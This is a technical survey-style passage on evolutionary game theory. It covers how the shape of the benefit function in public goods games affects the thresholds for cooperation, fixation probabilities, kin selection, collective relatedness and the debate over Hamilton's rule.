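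All gains therefore have the same weight, so only their sum matters. Because the steps of B always add up to b, the intermediate benefits cancel and the sum is b − nc. The area under g is (b − nc)/n, so cooperation has relative success if b > nc. In the five-player example with b = 4c, the gains added up to −c under all four shapes, so cooperation lacks relative success in every case.

The same cancellation is exact in a finite population. For any j from 1 to n − 1, the probability that a cooperator is in a group with j cooperators, summed over i = 1 to N − 1, is N/n. The sum is the same for a defector. Cooperators and defectors therefore receive B(j) equally often over the whole range of i, whatever its value, so it drops out.

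Only B(n) is different, because no defector can be in a group of n cooperators. For cooperators the corresponding total is (N − n)/n. It is 1 less than N/n because it leaves out the state i = N, in which every group consists of cooperators but no defectors are left to compete with. Cooperators also pay c in each of the N − 1 states, so

d(1) + … + d(N−1) = b(N − n)/n − c(N − 1)

and the condition for relative success is

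b/c > n(N − 1)/(N − n)

For groups of five, the cooperation threshold is:

| Population size N | Threshold for b/c |
|---|---|
| 6 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 20 | 6.33 |
| 100 | 5.21 |
| 1,000 | 5.02 |

Cooperation is harder in small populations because a cooperator shares the benefit with group members who make up a large part of its competition. If the group includes the whole population, no benefit is large enough to favor cooperation. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, by Hauert and McAvoy, analyzes this case. Someone who switches to cooperation may well earn a higher payoff, but everyone else receives the same extra benefit without giving anything up for it. Cooperators always earn c less than defectors, and the odds of losing a cooperator are e^(δc) to 1 at every step. Hauert and McAvoy describe refusing to contribute as spite when contributing would raise the player's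 own payoff, since the player gives up some payoff and deprives the others of more.

### From one family of functions to all of them

Hauert and McAvoy found the cancellation in a two-parameter family of public goods games, where the multiplier changes linearly from r₁, when one member of a group contributes, to rₙ, when all do. The good has economies of scale if rₙ is larger than r₁ and diminishing returns if it is smaller. Under weak selection, the condition for relative success is rₙ > n(N − 1)/(N − n), which does not depend on r₁. For instance, a good whose multiplier rises from 1 to 6 meets this condition in the same cases as one whose multiplier falls from 11 to 6.

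Wang and colleagues proved in 2026 that the same holds however the multiplier depends on the number of cooperators. Every benefit function with B(0) = 0 corresponds to some multiplier, so their theorem covers all the shapes in this subject. They also simulated populations of 100 playing in groups of five, for which the predicted threshold is 5.21. One multiplier rose linearly, another followed an exponential curve, and a third stayed at 1.1 unless all five members contributed, in which case it jumped to a higher value.

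The jump makes this last good nearly all-or-nothing. Four contributors give each member 0.88c, and a fifth raises this to about 5.2c. Even so, the long-run share of cooperators crossed one half at the predicted point, and it was about the same as for the other two functions when the multipliers for a fully cooperating group were equal. Wang and colleagues averaged each result over 15 runs, in which every player updated its strategy about 100 million times. The runs had to be this long because selection was weak (δ = 0.01) and the shares differed from one half by only a few percentage points.

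The theorem was implicit in older work. Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, studied games with any number of players and arbitrary payoffs. They write a_k for what a player of the first type earns when k co-players are of that type, and b_k for what a player of the second type earns in the same company. The first type has relative success if

Σ (N·a_k − a_(n−1)) > Σ (N·b_k − b_0), summed over k = 0, …, n − 1

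In a public goods game, a_k is B(k+1) − c and b_k is B(k). Substituting these and cancelling gives (N − n)b > n(N − 1)c, which is the same condition. Gokhale and Traulsen credit the large-population version to a 2009 paper by Kurokawa and Ihara. None of these earlier papers studied the shape of a benefit function, and the substitution is easy to overlook. Wang and colleagues call it surprising that the other multipliers drop out.

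In 2024, Allen and colleagues derived the same inequality differently, from a general condition for populations of any structure. They consider a set of n individuals who can jointly help one of their members. Each contributor pays c/n, and the chosen member receives b if everyone contributes. In a mixed population, selection favours this help if (N − n)b > n(N − 1)c, and they prove that the condition stays the same if partial contributions produce intermediate benefits. If each member is the recipient once, everyone pays c in total and receives b, as in a public goods game.

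Their work also covers conditional costs, where the shape does matter. For an all-or-nothing benefit, the condition becomes b > c, even in small populations. A conditional cost removes the losses below the provision point m, so the gains from switching add up to b − (n − m + 1)c instead of b − nc. In a large population with groups of five, the threshold for relative success is therefore 5 for m = 1, 3 for m = 3 and 1 for m = 5. The benefits still cancel as before, but the number of situations in which a cooperator pays now depends on m.

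### Groups of different sizes

Random mixing does not determine group size. Pires and Broom (2026) point out in *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* that a well-mixed population could play only in pairs, only in threes, or in both equally often. They model individuals who move independently between places and play with whomever they find there, which produces groups of many sizes.

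If group size does not depend on the players' strategies, the cancellation works separately for each size and leaves only the benefit in fully cooperating groups. In a large population, the benefit at each size counts in proportion to 1/n. Suppose players spend half their time in groups of two and half in groups of eight, and full cooperation gives each member b in both. The average of 1/n is 0.3125, so the threshold for relative success is 3.2, well below the threshold of 5 when every group has the average size. Small groups matter more because each player's contribution is more often the one that completes the good.

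### Adding punishers

Wang and colleagues extend the result to a population that also includes punishers. Punishers contribute like cooperators but also fine each defector in their group, which lowers their own payoff. The multiplier can depend on the numbers of cooperators and punishers in any way. Under weak selection and rare mutation, the long-run shares of the three strategies depend only on the multiplier's values when everyone in the group is a plain cooperator and when everyone is a punisher.

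If both kinds of contributor are equally productive, these two values are equal. Plain cooperators then make up more than a third of the population in the long run if the multiplier exceeds n(N − 1)/(N − n), the same threshold as without punishers. One third is the share each of the three strategies would have by chance. Punishers exceed that share at a lower multiplier. For N = 100, n = 5 and a fine of 0.1c that costs the punisher 0.01c, their threshold is 4.26, compared with 5.21 for plain cooperators.

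Fines help by an amount proportional to the fine minus its cost. They do not affect the cancellation because they do not depend on how much of the good the group produces. The rare-mutation assumption matters here because it ensures that the population never contains all three strategies at once.

### Stronger selection

Wang and colleagues prove their theorem for weak selection and name stronger selection as a subject for future work. For their own copying rule with two strategies, the formula for ρ_C/ρ_D already answers the question. It is exact for every δ, and δ only multiplies a total whose sign is fixed by b, c, n and N. The threshold is therefore the same at any strength of selection, while the long-run share of cooperators becomes more extreme as selection gets stronger. For N = 100 and n = 5, the shares for every benefit function are:

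| δc | b = 4c | b = 5.21c | b = 6c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44% | 50% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 50% | 82% |
| 1 | under 0.1% | 50% | over 99.9% |

Gokhale and Traulsen also state their condition for any strength of selection, but they model reproduction. In their version of the Moran process, an individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. Fitness grows exponentially with payoff, so the odds of gaining a cooperator rather than losing one are again e^(δd(i)) to 1.

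These exponential odds are essential. *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Wu, García and colleagues, 2013) compared the Fermi function with a very similar S-shaped copying rule based on the error function from statistics. In one three-player game, the same strategy was more common at every strength of selection under the Fermi function, but under the error function the more common strategy changed as selection grew stronger. In two-player games with two strategies, no copying rule of this kind can cause this reversal.

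In public goods games under strong selection, the error function makes the threshold for cooperation depend on the shape of the benefit function again. The probability of copying a player who earns less then falls off with the square of the payoff difference, so a few large differences can outweigh many small ones. In a large population with n = 5 and b = 4c, cooperators in the volunteer's dilemma (m = 1) have a large advantage when rare and a smaller disadvantage otherwise. In the all-or-nothing game (m = 5), they have a large advantage when common. Squaring the differences favours cooperation in both games, so cooperation gains relative success at b = 4c, below the usual threshold of 5c. It still fails to do so in the linear game and the game with m = 3.

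The cancellation holds for a wide range of processes when selection is weak, but for only some of them when selection is strong. The weak-selection result is safer to rely on because nobody knows the exact function by which people or animals imitate one another.

### Absolute success and the average benefit

Absolute success compares ρ_C with 1/N instead of with ρ_D. When selection is weak, each exponential in the formula for ρ_C is close to 1 minus its exponent's size, which gives

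ρ_C ≈ 1/N + (δ/N²) [(N − 1)d(1) + (N − 2)d(2) + … + 1·d(N − 1)]

The difference d(1) appears in all N − 1 terms of the original sum and d(N − 1) in only one, so payoffs matter most when cooperators are few. Most mutants' descendants die out early, before they could benefit from an advantage that exists only among many cooperators.

In a large population, this means weighting g(x) by 1 − x before taking the area. The gains from switching for k = 0, 1, …, n − 1 then have weights proportional to n, n − 1, …, 1, as Kurokawa and Ihara found in 2009. Gokhale and Traulsen derive the exact version for any N and conclude that the initial invasion is crucial.

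With these weights, the steps of the benefit function no longer collapse to b. The step from B(k) to B(k+1) counts n − k times. It is also part of B(k+1), B(k+2) and every later value up to B(n), which makes n − k values. The weighted steps therefore add up to B(1) + B(2) + … + B(n). The weights themselves add up to n(n + 1)/2, which is how often the cost counts. Dividing by n gives the condition for absolute success in a large population:

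the average of B(1), …, B(n) must exceed c(n + 1)/2

In a finite population, the right-hand side is larger by the same factor as before, (N − 1)/(N − n). Only the average height of the benefit function matters for this criterion, regardless of its steps, bends and plateaus.

For a step function the average is b(n − m + 1)/n, because the good exists for n − m + 1 of the n possible numbers of cooperators. The ratio b/c must then exceed n(n + 1)/(2(n − m + 1)). With five players the threshold is 3 for m = 1, 5 for m = 3 and 15 for m = 5. The linear function has the same average as the step function with m = 3, 0.6b, so its threshold is also 5.

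A similar calculation shows when cooperation resists a single defector, in the sense that ρ_D is below 1/N. Now the payoffs matter most when defectors are few, so the weights on the gains are 1, 2, …, n. The thresholds for groups of five in a large population are:

| Shape | b/c for ρ_C above 1/N | b/c for ρ_D below 1/N | b/c for ρ_C above ρ_D |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 (volunteer's dilemma) | 3 | 15 | 5 |
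| Concave, w = 1/2 | 3.60 | 8.16 | 5 |
| m = 2 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 5 |
| Linear | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| m = 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| m = 4 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Convex, w = 2 | 8.16 | 3.60 | 5 |
| m = 5 (all-or-nothing) | 15 | 3 | 5 |

Functions that rise early help cooperators invade, and those that rise late help them resist invasion. Each shape's gain in one column is offset by its loss in the other, so relative success, which combines the two, stays at 5.

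At b = 4c, the fixation probabilities themselves differ between shapes. With N = 100 and very weak selection (δc = 0.001), they deviate from 1/N by these amounts:

| Shape | Single cooperator | Single defector |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | −1.15% | +1.15% |
| m = 1 (volunteer's dilemma) | +1.38% | +3.68% |
| m = 3 | −1.15% | +1.15% |
| m = 5 (all-or-nothing) | −3.68% | −1.38% |

The shape of the benefit function raises or lowers both types' chances of taking over together, and the gap between them is always 2.3 percentage points. Both types take over more often than a neutral mutant in the volunteer's dilemma and less often in the all-or-nothing game.

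Pires and Broom call these two cases instability and bi-stability. They say that selection favours cooperation only if ρ_C is above 1/N and ρ_D is below it, so a game has to meet the thresholds in both of the first two columns. By this stricter standard, the required ratio depends strongly on the shape. Linear benefits and a provision point of m = 3 need a ratio of 5, while the volunteer's dilemma and the all-or-nothing game need 15.

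In Hauert and McAvoy's model, the average-benefit rule takes the form 2rₙ + r₁ > 3n(N − 1)/(N − n). The multiplier for a lone contributor now matters, though only half as much as the multiplier for a full group. (One sentence in their paper says that both types can be above 1/N only with economies of scale. Their own inequalities imply diminishing returns, in agreement with the table above.)

### The one-third law

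In a two-player game under weak selection in a large population, a strategy has absolute success if it earns more than its rival when it makes up one third of the population. This is because the average value of x under the weight 1 − x is 1/3, and if g is a straight line, its weighted average equals its value at that point.

Hauert and McAvoy find that this one-third law also holds for groups of any size in their model, but Gokhale and Traulsen say that it fails for games with more than two players. Both are right, because a multiplier that changes linearly makes g linear too, while most other benefit functions make it a curve. With five players, the law would give a threshold of 5.06 instead of 3 for the volunteer's dilemma, and 81 instead of 15 for the all-or-nothing game.

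The weights n, n − 1, …, 1 are the correct generalisation, and they do not depend on the details of reproduction. *On the Robustness of the Extension of the One‐Third Law of Evolution* (2011) shows that the same multiplayer rule holds in large populations for a broad class of models, in which individuals are interchangeable apart from the effects of selection and no single parent produces a large part of the next generation.

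The rule holds only under weak selection, whichever copying rule players use, because under strong selection fixation depends on the whole barrier that cooperators have to cross. Take the all-or-nothing game with N = 100 and b = 20c, well above the threshold. If selection is very weak, the descendants of one cooperator can easily drift by chance through the range where they are at a disadvantage. If δc = 1, they have to grow to nearly half the population while each of them earns less than the defectors, and the fixation probability falls below 10⁻¹⁶.

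### How this fits with stable mixtures

In a very large population, the volunteer's dilemma with b = 4c has a stable mixture with 29 per cent cooperators, while the linear game has no stable mixture. Yet the two games are identical when measured by relative success. These results are compatible because they apply to different stages of the same process.

In the volunteer's dilemma, selection pushes the population back towards the mixture, but the population can still leave by chance. With N = 100 and δc = 1, multiplying the odds at each step gives a barrier of about 10¹⁵ to 1 against losing all the cooperators and about 10²⁵ to 1 against losing all the defectors. Relative success depends on the ratio of these two numbers. It correctly implies that the mixture will almost certainly end in full defection, but for any realistic period the population would have about 29 cooperators in every hundred.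 Under much weaker selection, with δc = 0.01, the barriers shrink to less than 2 to 1, and selection hardly keeps the population near the mixture.

The assumption of rare mutation is therefore much stricter than it looks. Hauert and McAvoy note that without selection, a successful mutant takes over in about N² updates, which suggests that mutations are rare if they occur in fewer than one in N² updates. When selection is strong and the two types can coexist, they find that takeover times become "astronomical" and this guideline fails. In their calculations for groups of eight, populations with strongly diminishing returns stayed mixed. For the volunteer's dilemma above, mutations would have to be rarer than one in 10¹⁵ updates for the long-run formula to describe the population.

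Tipping points cause the opposite difficulty. In the all-or-nothing game with b = 6c, N = 100 and δc = 1, cooperation has relative success by a wide margin, since a cooperator is about three million times more likely to take over than a defector. But a cooperator takes over less than once in 10²² attempts. A population made up entirely of defectors, or entirely of cooperators, would stay that way for any length of time that matters, so the starting point is a much better guide to what to expect than the long-run share.

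Under weak selection, the theorem's predictions can hold even when mutations are more frequent than the N² guideline allows. Wang and colleagues ran their simulations with one mutation per thousand updates, ten times the guideline's limit for a population of 100, and the shares of cooperators still agreed with the predictions. Much more frequent mutation would break the agreement. If mutations keep a large population close to half cooperators, only the states near one half matter, and the gains again have the binomial weights 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16. Cooperators are then in the majority on average if b/c exceeds 2.67 for m = 3, 5 for linear benefits, and 16 for the volunteer's dilemma and the all-or-nothing game.

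## A general condition for relatives and any benefit function

So far we have assumed that groups form at random. In nature, group members are often relatives, so if one carries a gene for cooperating, the others are more likely than average to carry it too. Part of the benefit a cooperator gives its group then goes to carriers of the same gene.

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed this idea as a rule. Selection favours helping a relative if

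rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is 1 for clones, 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for cousins and 0 for random members of a large population.

For a linear public good, Hamilton's rule gives the cooperation threshold almost at once. A cooperator adds b/n to the benefit of every member, including itself. If its relatedness to each of the n − 1 others is r, selection favours cooperation when

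b/c > n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

This assumes that group members compete with the whole population rather than mainly with one another. For groups of five, the threshold falls from 5 among strangers to 1.67 among full siblings.

### Why one benefit and one cost are not enough

With a step function, the benefit of one individual's cooperation is not fixed, because it depends on what the others do. If the others are relatives, what they do also depends on whether that individual carries the gene for cooperation.

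Average relatedness is not enough to work this out. For example, two populations might both live in groups of six. In the first, every individual has exactly one clone in its group. In the second, one group in five is made up of six clones, and the other groups are made up of strangers. The average relatedness between group members is 1/5 in both populations, so a linear good has the same threshold, b > 3c.

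Now suppose the good requires three cooperators. In the population of pairs, a rare cooperator has at most one cooperating partner, so it never obtains the good. In the other population, it has a one in five chance of belonging to a group of six cooperators, so on average it gains if b > 5c. The outcome depends on how often three or more relatives occur together. As *The coalescent in finite populations with arbitrary, fixed structure* (2022) explains, associations between pairs are sufficient when effects on fitness are additive, but otherwise selection may depend on associations among any number of individuals.

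### Splitting a benefit function into joint effects

In 2024, Allen and colleagues proved a condition that accounts for these larger associations. They first split the benefit function into effects that each require a particular set of individuals to cooperate.

Take a group of three, and let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 for members who cooperate and 0 for those who don't. The product x₁x₂ is 1 only if both of the first two cooperate, and x₁x₂x₃ is 1 only if all three do. Any benefit function for three players has the form

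B = s₁(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + s₂(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + s₃x₁x₂x₃

with

- s₁ = B(1)
- s₂ = B(2) − 2B(1)
- s₃ = B(3) − 3B(2) + 3B(1)

The number s₁ is what one cooperator achieves alone. The number s₂ is what a pair achieves beyond the sum of its members' separate effects, and s₃ is whatever remains for the trio. The familiar shapes look like this:

| Shape | Each individual (s₁) | Each pair (s₂) | The trio (s₃) |
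|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | b/3 | 0 | 0 |
| m = 1 (volunteer's dilemma) | b | −b | b |
| m = 2 | 0 | b | −2b |
| m = 3 (all-or-nothing) | 0 | 0 | b |

Only the linear function consists entirely of individual effects. In the all-or-nothing game, individuals and pairs have no effect, and the whole benefit comes from the trio. The negative entries correct for double counting. In the volunteer's dilemma, two cooperators would produce 2b if their effects added up, but they produce only b, so each pair has an effect of −b.

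The cost fits into the same scheme. An unconditional cost is an effect of −c that each cooperator has on itself.

### Weighting each effect by collective relatedness

Each effect then needs a weight, which depends on how strongly the set that causes it shares genes with the individual that receives it. For a set S and a recipient g, collective relatedness is

r(S, g) = E[x_S (x_g − x̄)] / E[x̄(1 − x̄)]

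Here x_S is 1 if every member of S carries the cooperative allele and 0 otherwise, x_g is 1 if g carries it and 0 otherwise, and x̄ is the allele's share of the population. E is the long-run average when mutations are very rare. The numerator is large if the members of S often all carry the allele and g is then more likely than average to carry it too. The denominator measures genetic variation. When S is a single individual, the formula reduces to ordinary relatedness.

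The condition is a sum over all sets and all recipients. Cooperation has relative success if and only if

Σ (effect of S on g) × r(S, g) > 0

Under weak selection, the weights can be calculated from family trees. The total branch length for S is the sum of the lengths of all the branches connecting its members to their last common ancestor. The shorter this total, the less likely it is that a mutation has made the members differ. Collective relatedness is the average total after adding a random individual to S minus the total after adding g, all divided by the average total for two random individuals.

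In a large mixed population of organisms with one copy of each gene, the trees of two, three and four individuals have average total lengths of 2, 3 and 3.67, where one unit is the average time until two lines of descent meet. If g already belongs to S, adding it doesn't change the tree length, so the relatedness of a pair to one of its members is (3 − 2)/2 = 1/2, and that of a trio is (3.67 − 3)/2, or 1/3. The trio's value is lower because the members of a larger set less often all carry the same allele. Relatedness to outsiders is close to zero.

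A member of a group of three therefore gives full weight to its own effect, half weight to each of the two pairs it belongs to, and one-third weight to the trio:

B(1) + [B(2) − 2B(1)] + [B(3) − 3B(2) + 3B(1)]/3 = b/3

For strangers, B(1) and B(2) cancel, which reproduces the large-population threshold b > nc. With relatives the weights differ, and who receives the good determines whether the intermediate benefits still cancel.

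The condition holds for any strength of selection, but under strong selection the relatedness values depend on the game, which makes them hard to calculate. The condition also requires a population of fixed size and structure. The number of possible sets doubles with each additional individual, although the sum only needs to include sets whose members interact.

### Helping one individual together

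Allen and colleagues apply their condition to the joint help from the previous section, which they call the Collective Action Dilemma. The target, who receives b if all n members of a set S contribute, can now be an outsider as well as a member. (Their c is the total cost, but here c remains the cost to each contributor, so the total is nc.)

An unconditional cost is an individual effect. Its weight is the average relatedness of the members to themselves, r_self, and selection favours the action if

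b · r(S, g) > nc · r_self

A conditional cost is a joint effect of the whole set, with the set's relatedness to its own members, r(S), as its weight:

b · r(S, g) > nc · r(S)

For two or more contributors, r(S) is smaller than r_self, so conditional costs make the action easier to favour. If the target is a member of S, the same relatedness appears on both sides and cancels, leaving b > nc regardless of how closely the members are related.

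### Siblings who help another sibling

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have joked that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. Allen and colleagues ask what happens if Haldane needs the help of other siblings. Suppose n full siblings can together save another one. With unconditional costs, selection favours the rescue if

b > 2nc

For siblings, the benefit must exceed twice the total cost, as it must for a single helper under Hamilton's rule. Two siblings should sacrifice themselves if this saves more than four siblings, and three should if it saves more than six.

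The threshold does not depend on how much partial help achieves. It is the same whether two out of three rescuers achieve nothing, most of the rescue or all of it. In a 2023 preprint of the work, Allen, Khwaja and colleagues add that genetic dominance makes no difference either. Animals carry two copies of each gene, and dominance determines whether an individual with one cooperative and one selfish copy behaves like either type or something in between.

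A short calculation shows why the intermediate benefits drop out. Let p be the share of gene copies in the population that are cooperative, and let H(p) be the average help that a target receives, so that H(0) = 0 and H(1) = b. Selection depends on whether targets with more cooperative copies receive more help. Each child inherits independently, so once we know the four gene copies that the two parents carry, the helpers' behaviour gives no further information about the target's genes. The association between help and the target's genes therefore comes entirely from the parents.

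When p rises slightly, families with more cooperative copies become more common, and H rises in proportion to how strongly help depends on the number of copies:

H′(p) = covariance of help and cooperative copies / [p(1 − p)]

The target's expected share of cooperative copies is a quarter of the number among the parents, which gives a factor of 1/4. With rare mutations and weak selection, an allele's share drifts through all values of p, spending time at each in proportion to 1/[p(1 − p)]. The total weight of the help is therefore one quarter of the area under H′(p) from 0 to 1, and that area is H(1) − H(0) = b, whatever the shape of H between 0 and 1.

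The same calculation for costs uses the helper's own two copies, so each helper's cost has a weight of 1/2. Setting b/4 > nc/2 gives b > 2nc.

With conditional costs, the threshold for b falls as the number of helpers rises. Given the relatedness values in the 2024 paper's table and no dominance, b must be more than 1.5 times the total cost for two helpers, 1.29 times for three and 1.19 times for four. For very large groups of siblings, any net benefit is enough.

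### Siblings who share the good

The cancellation fails when the siblings produce a good for themselves, because a recipient's genes then influence the outcome through its own behaviour as well as through its genetic similarity to its siblings.

Suppose each of n siblings pays c to cooperate and each receives b if all of them do. The benefit to a member has weight r(S) and the cost has weight 1/2, so selection favours cooperation if

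b/c > 1 / [2r(S)]

With no dominance, Allen and colleagues give r(S) as 3/8 for two siblings, 31/96 for three, 19/64 for four and 433/1536 for five. For three siblings the threshold is therefore 96/62, or 1.55. Hamilton's rule with r = 1/2 gives the linear threshold, 2n/(n + 1).

| Siblings | All-or-nothing threshold for b/c | Linear threshold for b/c |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 1.50 |
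| 4 | 1.68 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 1.77 | 1.67 |

The linear and all-or-nothing goods have the same threshold for pairs. Without dominance, this holds for any two relatives and any benefit function, because the pair's collective relatedness equals the average of each member's relatedness to itself and to its partner. With three or more siblings, the all-or-nothing good is harder to sustain than the linear one. In very large families, both thresholds approach 2.

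The same relatedness values are enough to test other provision points. Sets that exclude the recipient have a weight of 1/4, as in the rescue. For three siblings and m = 2, each of the three pairs has an effect of b and the trio has an effect of −2b. Two of the pairs include the recipient and one does not, so the total weight of the benefit is 3/8 + 3/8 + 1/4 − 2(31/96) = 34/96. The threshold is 48/34, or 1.41, which is lower than the linear one. For five siblings the arithmetic gives:

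| Shape | Threshold for b/c, five siblings |
|---|---|
| m = 1 (volunteer's dilemma) | 1.77 |
| m = 2 | 1.61 |
| m = 3 | 1.58 |
| m = 4 | 1.61 |
| m = 5 (all-or-nothing) | 1.77 |
| Linear | 1.67 |

All six thresholds would be 5 among strangers in a large population, but among siblings the thresholds are lowest for goods with an intermediate provision point. For every shape, the parents' genes contribute b/4 to the total, as they did in the rescue. The rest comes from differences between siblings, who differ only if at least one parent carries both alleles. Such parents tend to have some children who cooperate and some who don't, so a child's own contribution is more likely to be decisive when the good needs an intermediate number of cooperators.

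Dominance can reverse the order of the linear and all-or-nothing thresholds. If one copy of the cooperative allele is enough to make its carrier cooperate, the all-or-nothing threshold for three siblings falls to 1.48, slightly below the linear one. If cooperation requires two copies, the threshold rises to 1.68. All these differences are small compared with the effect of being siblings.

### Relatedness when behaviour changes gradually

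*Relatedness and synergies of kind and scale in the evolution of helping* (Peña, Nöldeke and Lehmann, 2015) examines whether cooperators can increase from low numbers and where a mixture might settle, which relative success does not show. It considers populations in which everyone cooperates with some probability x, except for mutants, whose probability is slightly higher or lower.

They add the effect on relatives to the gain from switching. When a player switches to cooperation, each of the n − 1 others gains B(k+1) − B(k), so the inclusive gain from switching is

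[1 + κ(n − 1)] · [B(k+1) − B(k)] − c

where κ is a measure of relatedness that allows for competition between relatives. Dividing by the first bracket leaves the ordinary gain from switching with a lower cost, c/[1 + κ(n − 1)]. When the whole group shares the good, then, relatedness acts exactly like a discount on the cost. Diminishing returns still produce a stable mixture and increasing returns still produce a tipping point, although a large enough discount can remove either of them.

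In groups of five with κ = 1/4, the discount halves the cost, so a game with b = 4c has the same outcome as a game with b = 8c among strangers:

| Shape | Strangers, b = 4c | κ = 1/4, b = 4c |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Full defection | Full cooperation |
| m = 1 | Stable at 29% | Stable at 41% |
| m = 3 | Tipping point at 29%, stable at 71% | Tipping point at 17%, stable at 83% |
| m = 5 | Tipping point at 71% | Tipping point at 59% |

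The percentages are now probabilities of cooperating. Above the tipping point for m = 5, full cooperation is stable.

κ can be small even when relatives live near each other, because they may compete for the same breeding places. In a standard model where groups exchange migrants and all adults die after breeding, this competition exactly offsets the benefit of helping kin, and κ is zero. If instead half the adults survive, one offspring in ten migrates and each group has ten adults, the formula quoted by Peña and colleagues gives κ = 0.044. The linear threshold then falls only from 10 to about 7.2.

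Relatedness and the shape of the benefit function interact in more complicated ways when the good does not reach everybody. For example, some bacteria burst and release substances that help the survivors, so only non-cooperators benefit. If returns increase strongly enough in such cases, relatedness can create both a stable mixture of cooperators and non-cooperators and a tipping point.

If the whole group shares the good and a single cooperator produces nothing, so that B(1) = 0, full defection remains stable however large κ is. For example, if the good requires three cooperators, even a group of five clones that each cooperate with a probability of 1 per cent produces it only about once in 100,000 games. A slightly more cooperative mutant loses payoff by contributing more often, and its group still almost never produces the good.

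### Families that cooperate all at once

A mutation can also turn a defector into a full cooperator. The mutant's relatives in the group then cooperate too, and a large family may reach the provision point without outside help.

In *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha (2013) worked out when such a mutant can spread from very low numbers. In their model, more successful groups are more likely to found the next generation's groups, and more successful individuals leave more offspring within each group. A fixed share of individuals then migrates at random. Because the mutant is rare, the only other cooperators in its group are relatives who inherited the same gene. Under weak selection, the mutant spreads if its average payoff over the possible numbers of such relatives is positive.

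The number of relatives in a group varies far more than it would if each member had an independent chance of being one, because a family that is large in one generation tends to be large in the next. Schonmann and colleagues prove that the share of relatives follows a distribution with a long tail. When average relatedness in a large group is 0.1, there is a 2.6 per cent chance that relatives make up more than a third of the group. If each member had an independent 10 per cent chance of being a relative, practically nobody would be in a group with that many. Earlier work by Boyd and Richerson had assumed independence and concluded that cooperation could not start in large groups with low relatedness.

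The supplement applies this condition to a step good in groups of 20. With b = 5c, rare cooperators can spread if relatedness exceeds 0.071 when the good needs four cooperators, or 0.194 when it needs eight. For a linear good with the same b, the threshold from Hamilton's rule is 0.158. Under the same distribution, the required relatedness is about two thirds for an all-or-nothing good and zero for the volunteer's dilemma. So cooperation is easier to start than with linear benefits when the provision point is low, and harder when it is high. A relatedness of 0.071 is compatible with four or five of the 20 members migrating each generation, and 0.158 with only about two.

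Their main example is a linear game that groups repeat many times. Cooperators contribute in the first round and continue only if enough others did too, so most of the cost is conditional. In groups of 20, with a benefit of five times the cost and at least four contributors needed for cooperators to continue, the required relatedness falls from 0.20 for a single round to 0.087 for ten rounds and 0.040 for a hundred. Small families lose only the cost of the first round, while the rare large ones collect the benefits of all the later rounds.

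Once cooperators are common, they may persist without relatives in their groups. Kristensen, Ohtsuki and Chisholm examine this possibility in *Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* by letting the tendency to form groups with kin change over time and asking what happens to cooperation when that tendency declines.

In one example, eight people share the meat from a hunt that needs at least five hunters, and b = 3c. Among strangers, a hunter is decisive at most 29 per cent of the time, so cooperation could persist only if b exceeded 3.4c. As grouping with kin becomes more common, a tipping point and a stable mixture appear. The tipping point then falls as kin grouping increases further, and once it reaches zero, even a rare cooperative type can spread. If a leader recruits the other seven members one by one, this happens when about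 half the recruits are the leader's kin, because a cooperator then has a one in three chance of belonging to a family of five or more.

If kin grouping later declines, cooperation survives at levels of kin grouping too low for it to have started, but in this example it disappears before all group members are strangers. Restoring a little kin grouping does not bring it back. In another example, the hunt needs only four people and a failed hunt costs half as much as a successful one. Cooperation there persists even after people stop hunting with relatives. A population of defectors would also be stable, so the outcome depends on whether kin once hunted together.

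Kristensen and colleagues' model shows that human cooperation could have developed in this sequence, but the evidence that it did is indirect. They mention, for example, that early humans transported materials about 13 kilometres before 1.6 million years ago but hundreds of kilometres after 130,000 years ago, which suggests growing contact beyond the family. The model also assumes that all offspring compete in one global pool, so it leaves out the local competition that can cancel the advantage of helping kin.

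Kin can start cooperation here but not in the model of Peña and colleagues because the mutation here is larger. If everyone had a tiny probability of joining a hunt, doubling it would never bring five hunters together. But a gene that makes its carriers join every hunt can produce five hunters in a single family.

### The dispute over Hamilton's rule

Biologists have argued for decades about whether Hamilton's rule holds when benefits are nonlinear. The answer depends on what b and c mean. If b is the effect of one act of help in a particular game, a step good has no single b. A common response is to define b and c by statistical regression, as the slopes of the best linear fit predicting offspring numbers from an individual's own cooperation and its partners' cooperation. Van Veelen (2018), in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, points out that the rule cannot fail under this definition.

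Allen (2025) points out in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* that, despite this guarantee, the rule predicts nothing new, because fitting the line requires knowing how the trait's frequency changed. And if success is greatest at an intermediate level of help, fitting a straight line to the data gives a "benefit" from which we can learn little about how help works or what would happen at another frequency.

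Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, keeps the regression but lets the fitted curve bend. If help has a linear and a quadratic effect on the recipient, for example, the rule becomes

b₀,₁r₀,₁ + b₀,₂r₀,₂ > c

with a separate benefit and a separate relatedness for each term. More complicated interactions need more terms. An earlier working paper, *The generalized version of Hamilton's rule*, describes the result as a set of rules, one for every model of how social behaviour affects fitness. All of them give the right direction of selection, so the choice between them depends on which model describes the interaction.

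In the University of Amsterdam's *The science of sacrifice* (2025), van Veelen says that the result closes the debate. The journal was more measured, judging it "not entirely new" but valuable and convincing. The result does clarify why both sides could be right about their own definitions, but, like the older regression method, it describes a change that has already happened. The condition of Allen and colleagues instead predicts the outcome under weak selection from the game and the family trees alone.

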